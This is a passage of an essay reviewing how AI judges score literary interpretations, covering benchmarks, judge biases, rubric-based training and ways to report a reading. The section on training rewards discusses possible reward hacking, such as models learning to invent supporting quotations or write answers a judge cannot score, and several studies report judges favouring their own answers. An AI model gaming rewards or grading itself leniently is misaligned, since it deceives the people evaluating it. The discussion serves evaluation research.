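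The judge should also have to quote the words it bases each verdict on. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested a method that ties scores to quoted passages, keeps the judge's interpretation of the criteria fixed, and adjusts its scores to match the scale people use. Agreement with human scores improved in most of the settings tested, but the three changes were tested together, so the quotations may not have caused the improvement.

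### What LALA measured

The LALA benchmark of October 2026 has an ideal answer for each of its 236 questions, but about 50 of these answers are only examples of a correct response. Six of the eleven experts who wrote them then scored 4,012 answers from the 17 models. They used a rubric to judge how fully each answer covered the ideal one and whether it was accurate and relevant. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and Foster and colleagues report them as percentages.

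Answers to the 40 literary analysis questions scored poorly, averaging 35.1% from the human assessors, compared with 45.3% for logic. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two model judges, gave them 26.0%. Sol scored them far higher for relevance (83.7%) than for accuracy (36.9%). Coverage was lower still, at 27.6%, but that score is harder to interpret than the accuracy score because an answer can miss the expert's points by being shallow or by making different, equally sound ones.

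On the Othello question, which wrongly presents a tender speech as evidence of jealousy, the 17 answers earned 10 of a possible 34 points from the human assessors. They earned only 4 points on "Drop the lore man", the reply with two opposite meanings. A good answer would have presented both meanings as possible, but DeepSeek R1's answer was that the listener did not want to hear the backstory "at all". Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answer was that the listener was keen to hear everything, and it mentioned the other meaning only to dismiss it.

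A third question presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply and asked how the new style changed it. The human assessors gave all 17 answers zero. Sol, also one of the models tested, treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

### Why a good ranking can hide bad verdicts

Sol and the human assessors ranked the models almost identically. The rank correlation was 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match, and they agreed on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs. Two "base" models, which had learned from large amounts of text but had not then been trained to answer questions, made the ranking easier because they scored close to zero. Without them, the correlation was still 0.982.

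Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. Foster and colleagues paired each model's human score on a question with Sol's average score for that model on the same question, and found a correlation of 0.619. About a fifth of the pairs differed by at least one point on the two-point scale.

Both results can be true because errors partly cancel in an average. The typical gap between paired scores was 0.42 points. If such gaps were independent and equally likely in either direction, their average over 222 questions would typically be about 0.03 points, or 1.4% of the maximum. The top three models were at least four percentage points apart, so a judge could score many answers wrongly and still put those models in the right order. Sol's general strictness also hardly affects the ranking, because it lowers every model's score.

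The 0.619 does not measure Sol's accuracy, however, because Sol and the human assessors never scored the same answers. The humans scored answers to the original questions, while Sol and the weaker judge, Qwen3 14B, scored answers to as many as ten reworded versions of each question. Qwen wrote nearly all the rewordings, and some changed the task. For example, "Miltonic sonnet" became a "sonnet inspired by Milton".

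On some questions the scores differed widely. The human assessors gave the models an average of 88% on one literary question, where Sol gave them 2%. On another question the humans gave them zero and Sol gave them 47%. Qwen's averages were close to Sol's both times (5% and 42%), so a random error by Sol probably didn't cause the differences. The rewording or the human scoring is a more likely cause, but it's impossible to tell which because each answer has only one human score.

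Sol and Qwen scored the same 36,227 answers and gave the same score to 66.5% of them. They gave scores at opposite ends of the scale to only 0.6%, or roughly 200 answers. One of these was the GPT-OSS 120B answer that included an invented vinyl record. Qwen had been given the ideal answer, which explains the joke by referring to Rob's shirt, but still wrote that the response "fully covers the ideal response".

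Qwen's lenient scoring also affected its ranking of the models. It ranked GPT-OSS second of the 17, while Sol and the human assessors both ranked it eleventh. On the Hamlet question, Qwen gave an average of 28.5%, while the human assessors gave no marks and Sol gave almost none.

Someone could reasonably rely on Sol's ranking to choose between models, because errors in individual verdicts tend to average out, but not on a single verdict to decide whether to trust one reading of a poem.

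### Sound inferences marked down

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows what such errors look like by comparing a model judge's scores with people's. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations, and three trained people scored each one in a sample of 60.

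In one excerpt the interviewer exclaims, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added information "not explicitly stated". In another excerpt, a model interpreted the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" as describing "extensive experience as an educator". Human raters gave this 2.22, while the judge gave it full marks and called it faithful.

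So the judge rejected an obvious inference and accepted a doubtful one that used the right vocabulary. A judge that did the same with Blake would penalise "the bed of crimson joy suggests sexual pleasure" and reward an empty remark about roses. The judge's definition of faithfulness warned against "unsupported" information but did not explain what counts as support. VeriGray's strict definition of Fabricated would not have helped, since it also excludes ordinary interpretation. A better instruction would tell the judge to look for words that make the inference reasonable and quote them.

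Han and colleagues suggest using model judges to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest, but their own evidence for this is thin. The judge and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom, in opposite orders, but two random rankings of five models would share a bottom pair one time in ten. The judge ranked GPT-5.1, the human raters' favourite, third. LALA supports this use better because it has 17 models and a stronger judge.

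### Comparing concepts instead of words

*Inductive Conceptual Rating* (ICR) leaves the interpretation to people. Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, designed it for summaries of long collections of text, such as survey responses. It has four steps:

1. Several researchers read the source and work out its main themes, settling differences by discussion or by measuring their agreement.
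2. They list the concepts in the human summary and, separately, those in the model's summary, without using a ready-made list of categories.
3. They compare the two lists to find what the model kept, distorted, left out or made up.
4. They calculate a score from the matches and errors:

$$\text{ICR} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + TN + FN}$$

*TP* counts concepts the model got right, *FN* those it missed and *FP* those it wrongly added. *TN* counts concepts that are rightly absent, which are hard to count because there is no natural list of concepts a summary should leave out.

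In Perez and colleagues' example, the human baseline for a text about climate change has four concepts. The model's summary includes three, omits policy interventions, and adds that carbon taxes are universally adopted. With no true negatives, the ICR score is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Perez and colleagues describe the missing 40% as unsupported or misleading additions, but half of it is an omission. A summary that captured three of five concepts and invented nothing would also score 0.6. Anyone using ICR to look for fabrication should therefore report additions and omissions separately.

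Perez and colleagues tried ICR on five sets of workplace survey responses, ranging from 50 to 800 responses:

| Responses | Human summary | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The most useful result is in the second row, where Sonnet's summary of the 100 responses scored 0.91 on an automatic measure of similarity in wording, higher than the human summary, but only 0.35 on ICR. A summary can evidently be worded much like its source and still miss most of what people found in that source.

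The gap between humans and models is less convincing, because the human summaries came from the same thematic analysis as the baseline. Perez and colleagues also conclude that models improve with more data, but Sonnet did best on the smallest dataset. Both models are now old.

For a poem, ICR would bring back the problem of the single ideal answer, because a valid theme that the first team overlooked would count as a false addition. Pooling themes from two or three teams working independently would at least widen the baseline.

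### Self-preference, length and formatting

An answer's author and appearance also affect how model judges score it. In LALA, Sol ranked itself second, while the human assessors ranked it third.

| Model | Human score | Sol's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1% | 41.6% | 9.5 |
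| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1% | 38.1% | 11.0 |

Sol graded its own answers much less strictly than those of the other leading models. The record labels it received included the name of the model being judged, so it could identify its own answers without recognising their style. But the two columns come from different answers, and Sol may have handled the reworded questions better.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the effect more directly. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge they took the criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated how often the judge passed it anyway:

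$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{rate of wrong passes for its own answers}}{\text{average rate for unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on the code tests was 20, although 97% of its verdicts there were correct. On simple instructions like the one about commas, most judges had ratios only slightly above 1, and the effect was statistically clear for just two of them.

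The researchers also tested the judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers almost 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama judges did not favour their own answers. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

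Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger on criteria that count against an answer, and "invents a line, event or speaker" is such a criterion. A project should therefore check quotations with a search program where it can, and use a judge from a different model family for the remaining vetoes.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o showed almost no preference, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version 12 points more often. All five usually preferred a complete answer to one that broke off early, so length alone did not determine their choices.

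Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, by margins of 40 to 76 points. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. An essay on a poem is normally plain prose, so a project comparing essays with bulleted answers should put both into the same format before scoring.

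A model judge may also reward detail without checking it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that model judges of answers about images favoured the more informative-sounding answer. When that answer was the wrong choice half the time, their accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. A judge that doesn't check the poem would presumably also favour a detailed account of a line that isn't there.

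### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. The model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No published study seems to have done this for readings of literature, scripture or law, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model to follow complicated instructions. Its average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and its answers became a third shorter, so the rubric did not encourage padding. But the researchers used those same prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably inflates the result. The score on the training prompts peaked in the third round and then declined.

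*Writer-R1* (2026) applies the method to open-ended writing. If the judge returns no usable score, the program gives the answer a reward of 0.4 out of 1. A poor answer might get less than that, so in principle a model could learn to write answers that the judge cannot score. For interpretations, it would be safer to score the answer again or leave it out.

The survey of rubric-guided training describes overfitting to a brittle rubric as reward hacking. A model trained on the rubric for Blake's poem might learn to mention possession as an alternative reading of every poem. If the judge often missed invented quotations, training could make them more common, because a line written to fit an argument will usually support it better than anything the poet wrote. Nobody appears to have tested whether reward hacking of this kind occurs when models are trained to interpret texts.

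### Checking the judge

Before relying on a model judge, a project should test it on answers whose faults it already knows.

Evaluators can test a model judge with planted fabrications, each made by replacing one real quotation in a sound reading with an invented one and leaving the rest unchanged. The judge should reject the altered version and accept the original. Testing the originals matters because a judge that calls every quotation invented would also catch every plant. A judge that catches all 20 of 20 plants could still miss as many as 14% of such inventions, because a judge with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. If it catches all 100 of 100 plants, that figure falls to 3%.

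The texts should be new, so that the judge can't rely on memory. Cameron's test of whether models could detect biblical allusions included newly written imitations of Cormac McCarthy. All three models found every planted allusion. On three imitations with no allusions, two models reported none and GPT-5 tentatively suggested one. Three passages are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the design is worth copying.

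Evaluators can test a judge with two sound but rival readings. For the question about Blake's worm, they write one answer about secrecy and one about possession, with the same length, format and care, and have people confirm that the two are about equally good. The judge should score them similarly. The evaluators then remove possession from the reference readings and run the test again. If the possession answer loses points, the judge is matching answers to the list.

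The theologian Christoph Heilig asked OpenAI models to rate increasingly absurd versions of a plain text about a man, a wet street and a surveillance camera. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high marks to near-gibberish such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", even with reasoning switched on. A model that judges interpretations should be tested on similar nonsense, perhaps "The worm haemorrhages the rose's silence into the ontology of night", and should give it no points for evidence. The test phrases should also be new, because Heilig noticed that GPT began calling some of his a "literary experiment" after an earlier version of the experiment appeared.

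A related test weakens one feature of a good answer at a time. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) did this with literary passages and found that simpler vocabulary lowered scores by only 0.4 points, while damage to structure lowered them by 2.8 and loss of voice by 2.3. For an interpretation, one could delete the evidence and keep the elegant prose, and if the score hardly changes, the judge is grading style.

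Agreement between model judges cannot replace these tests. Judges built on the same model may agree because they make the same mistakes. *SAGE* (2026), a system that reviews literary judgements over several rounds, reported more than 94% agreement between its model evaluators but had not yet tested whether this holds across model families.

Finally, several people and the model judge should score the same set of ordinary answers, with the authors' names hidden. LALA did neither. The project should then look at individual disagreements as well as the correlation, and read the judge's reasons for the answers it passed.

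## Deciding when a reading may be presented as established

Suppose a chatbot's reading of *The Sick Rose* has passed every check. Its quotations match the poem, its inferences are supported, and a well-tested model judge has given it full marks. A teacher who wants to put the reading on a handout still can't tell from these results whether to write "the poem means", "the poem can mean" or "a chatbot suggests".

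### What a passed check leaves open

Jing argues that a reading can deservedly pass every local test without being established. Jing uses "established" to mean roughly that other people may treat the reading as a starting point, by citing it, teaching it or building on it. An established reading can still be false, and scholars need not all agree with it.

Jing's main example is the history report mentioned earlier. Its citations are all real, but its central claim repeats one secondary work and ignores the counterevidence. The writer also doesn't explain why the earlier historian's generalisation applies to this case. The report should pass a fact-check, but a journal would be wrong to call it a finished historical interpretation on that basis.

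Repeating another scholar's claim is not a fault in itself, since encyclopedias do it routinely. The report would be unobjectionable if its writer attributed the claim to the earlier historian and said they had not examined the counterevidence. Jing allows for this and does not object to results that their authors label as leads for further research.

The mistake, which Jing calls *standing substitution*, occurs when five conditions are met. A result has passed a valid check. Someone then makes a stronger claim and justifies it mainly by that pass. That person adds no new evidence or argument to match the stronger claim, and no longer keeps to the limits of the original check.

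Jing tests the last condition by restoring the omitted limits and seeing whether the claim has to be narrowed. Suppose the handout says "Verified: the worm stands for secrecy", but the only check was a search for the quotations. The claim then has to be narrowed to "Verified: the quoted words are in the poem." A footnote about the search would not be enough, because most students would still take "verified" to cover the interpretation.

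Numbers can mislead in the same way. In Jing's second example, a program finds a pattern in how words occur together in a collection of texts, and anyone can rerun it and get the same figures. A paper then calls the pattern an event in the history of a concept and infers a social cause. The rerun supports only the figures. To support the claims about history and cause, the researchers would have to study what the words meant, allow for differences of date and genre, and look for texts that contradict them.

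Jing proposes five public requirements for anyone who presents an interpretation as established:

1. State which materials and versions the reading uses, what it leaves out, and whether other people can get access to them.
2. Record facts, model output and the researcher's own interpretation separately.
3. Make failure count. "Not enough evidence" must be a possible result, and authors must visibly weaken or withdraw a reading that cannot survive an objection.
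4. Keep dated versions of the test, including its materials and scoring, and revise it when new evidence changes the question.
5. Name who made the judgement, who can explain it and who can withdraw it. A model's name is not enough.

The argument is conceptual and includes no benchmark. Jing suggests that the limits on a result may gradually be lost as it moves from a technical report into publicity, but leaves others to test this. It is also unclear how much new evidence a stronger claim needs. The five requirements don't specify when a historian who has answered three objections can stop looking for a fourth.

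Jing concedes that meeting all five conditions would not make a reading true. Someone could publish the reading that Blake's rose is a prostitute, and include an edition, line numbers, a named author and a promise to withdraw it if necessary, but it would still fit the poem only loosely.

### Context, and when a reading is wrong

Kommers and colleagues go further and reject the idea that one standard set of tasks could measure how well AI handles culture. They propose *computational hermeneutics*, which applies ideas from the study of interpretation to evaluating AI. They start from three claims. The first is that meaning depends on context, so *Huckleberry Finn* is not quite the same book for a reader today as for an American in the nineteenth century. The second is that several readings can be valid at once. The third is that readings naturally conflict, as when one critic thinks Warhol's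 soup cans attack American consumerism and another thinks they celebrate it.

They conclude from this that evaluators should test a model over several exchanges, include the people who use it, and measure the cultural context as well as the output. One benchmark they cite contrasts the norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos.

Scoring a single answer about Blake's poem would not show how a chatbot handles objections or how well its answer serves different readers. An evaluator might therefore follow up the secrecy reading by asking why the hidden bed was joyful. A good chatbot would narrow its claim, while a poor one might abandon the reading at once or repeat it unchanged. The evaluator could also watch how students use the answer, and judge it separately for a class on eighteenth-century verse and for a casual reading group.

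One objection is that these principles give no way to tell when a reading is wrong. Kommers and colleagues say that judgements about culture are possible but "depend crucially on the underlying assumptions" of the interpreter, and they give no rule for rejecting a reading. If a reading only has to suit its context, the broken-promise reading might seem acceptable just because a reading group likes it.

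Context also cannot settle a disagreement between two readers who share it. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* criticizes Hirsch but takes seriously his question of what principle could decide between two people who disagree about a text at the same moment. It answers that anyone who argues for a reading already appeals to criteria, so a theory of interpretation has to supply some.

A defender of computational hermeneutics can reply that although frames vary, a reading can still fail within the frame it declares. A usable rule from Razeghi is that an alternative reading is warranted only if evidence within the declared frame supports it, or if it openly depends on a different frame or an extra assumption. Anything else is a hypothesis, and the writer should label it as one.

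Under this rule, the broken-promise reading fails for every reading group because the line it quotes is not in the poem. The reading of the rose as the Christian gospel can pass, but only if its religious frame is stated.

Razeghi's rule is too permissive about extra assumptions. A chatbot could write, "Assuming that worms in Blake always break promises, this one has broken a promise." That claim is properly conditional but worthless, because there is no reason to accept the assumption. A judge should therefore also ask for evidence for the assumption. Even then, two readers may have good reasons for different frames, and Razeghi's rule provides no way to choose between them. In that case, the judge can only report both readings with their frames.

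### Settling an ambiguity silently

Even a warranted reading can mislead if a chatbot presents it alone. In their paper of March 2026, Gur-Arieh and colleagues define ambiguity collapse as a model's giving a single meaning to a term that legitimately has several, in a way that bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle it. They list nine possible harms at three levels:

| Level | Harm | In plain words |
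|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop weighing the alternatives themselves. |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Students lose practice at interpreting. |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | A model's developers settle questions that judges or other accountable people used to settle. |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Other readings and borderline cases disappear from view. |
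| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's values decide the matter, but the answer looks neutral. |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early reading becomes the default because people keep reusing it. |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different models all choose the same reading. |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | People use one word in different senses without noticing, or an alliance built on a vague word falls apart. |
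| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to leave a question open. |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their literary example from a tutorial for a Khan Academy chatbot. Asked about the green light at the end of Daisy's dock in *The Great Gatsby*, the chatbot replied that it stood for "my yearning for the past" and for the hope of being with Daisy again. They object that this treats an open symbol as settled. But the word "my" suggests that the chatbot was playing Gatsby, who might well give a single answer, which weakens the example. The answer would do harm if a student copied it into an essay as what the light means in the novel.

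A more convincing example comes from Iowa, where a school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to look for library books that a new law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, because some passages allude to sex. A "yes" or "no" leaves out the reasons on each side, which a librarian would need in order to decide.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list and illustrate risks in their taxonomy, but they did not measure how often the harms occur. The evidence for some harms is thin. They support the last one partly by analogy with heavy GPS users, who form weaker spatial memories when they navigate without it. They also accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, just as a translator has to choose a word even if the original phrase has two meanings. Much of the harm then comes from not telling the reader about the choice, and a short note would prevent it.

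### Listing readings that nobody could defend

A chatbot that always lists alternatives can also do harm. Asked about Blake's worm, it might reply that the worm could represent secrecy, possessiveness, a broken promise, the guillotine or venereal disease. Someone new to the poem couldn't tell that the first two have much better support. The answer would also be nearly impossible to mark wrong, because it doesn't commit to any reading.

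Razeghi's standards prevent some of this padding. Two alternatives count as different only if they differ in conclusion, evidence or frame, so "secrecy" and "concealment" would count as one reading. But Razeghi also requires at least two alternatives whenever the evidence permits more than one. A model trained to do this might learn to supply a second reading even when it had not found a good one.

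A better rule would use the grades proposed earlier. An answer should include a rival reading if it would earn at least "moderate" under the declared frame. It should mention a weak reading only if the user is likely to meet it elsewhere, and should say that it is weak. The teacher's handout would then include the possession reading but not the guillotine or broken-promise readings. The teacher would discuss the prostitute reading only if a student raised it.

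Whether to mention a borderline rival reading depends on what the reader will do with the answer. If a Muslim asks whether to hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, omitting two schools' ruling could lead the person to a different decision, and including it takes only one more sentence. The case for including a rival is weaker with a poem, because a student can reread eight lines and notice what the handout missed, while a long list of weak readings may discourage the student from trying.

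Evaluators can also check whether a passage is ambiguous instead of demanding alternative readings every time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that tests each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to a person as a borderline case. A teacher could similarly ask about the worm in several wordings and look into any disagreement among the answers. Agreement would tell the teacher less, because models may all favour the same familiar reading.

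### A form for reporting a reading

The form below combines Jing's requirements with Razeghi's demands for a declared frame, traceable evidence and a human who approves the result. Ms Hale, the teacher, is invented. The line numbers follow the University of Toronto's online text of Blake's poem.

| Entry | *The Sick Rose* |
|---|---|
| Claim | The poem can be read as making secrecy part of what is destructive in the worm's love. |
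| Frame | The coherence of the 1794 text. This is not a claim about what Blake intended. |
| Evidence | For: "invisible" (line 2), "night" (line 3), and "dark secret love" (line 7), which destroys the rose's life (line 8). Against: the rose's bed was apparently hidden too, and it was joyful (lines 5–6). |
| Outside knowledge used | The common idea that hiding a love can harm the person loved. Nothing from Blake's life or his other poems. |
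| Strongest rival reading | The worm destroys the rose because it wants to own it. This explains "found out thy bed" (line 5) better and "secret" worse. Both readings could be true. |
| What would overturn it | Evidence that "secret" here means something other than "hidden", such as "intimate". A reading that explained lines 2, 3 and 7 equally well, and the joyful bed better, would weaken it. |
| Who answers for it | Ms Hale, who checked a chatbot's draft against the poem. She will explain the reading to anyone who asks, and can correct or withdraw the handout. |

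The entry on what would overturn the claim depends on the frame, so anyone who changes the frame has to fill in that entry again. If someone found a letter in which Blake said the worm stood for jealousy, this claim would survive, because it is about the poem, but the claim "Blake meant that secrecy destroys love" would be much weaker.

The form would also have exposed the problem with Jing's history report. Selective quotation can make the evidence entry look sound, but the writer would also have to name the strongest rival explanation and the primary sources that might overturn the report's explanation. If those entries were blank, readers would see that the work was unfinished.

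A chatbot can fill in all seven entries fluently, which is a danger. Razeghi uses the term *false transparency* for long explanations that give readers no real way to test a decision, and warns that a model may produce its stated reasons after making the decision. A writer, human or machine, may also choose a weak rival reading because it is easy to beat. When much depends on the reading, someone other than the writer should fill in the rival and the possible refutation.

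Razeghi's proposals, like Jing's, are conceptual, so they provide no evidence that such a form would improve anyone's judgement. In a simple trial, researchers could give two groups the same readings, some deliberately one-sided, and give only one group the completed forms. If that group caught no more of the one-sided readings than the other group did, the forms would not be worth filling in.

Jing says the requirements should match the risk, and a full form would be absurd for a casual question. A chatbot could say, "Going by the poem alone, I'd connect the worm's secrecy with the harm it does, though possessiveness is a good rival explanation." A legal brief or a religious ruling needs the full form. If its author cannot identify the sources or find anyone to take responsibility for the reading, the author should present the reading only as a lead.

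Ms Hale can correct her own handout, but another teacher may already have copied the claim without the rest of the form. Interpretive lock-in might begin this way. The claim itself therefore has to include the qualification, so it begins "The poem can be read as".
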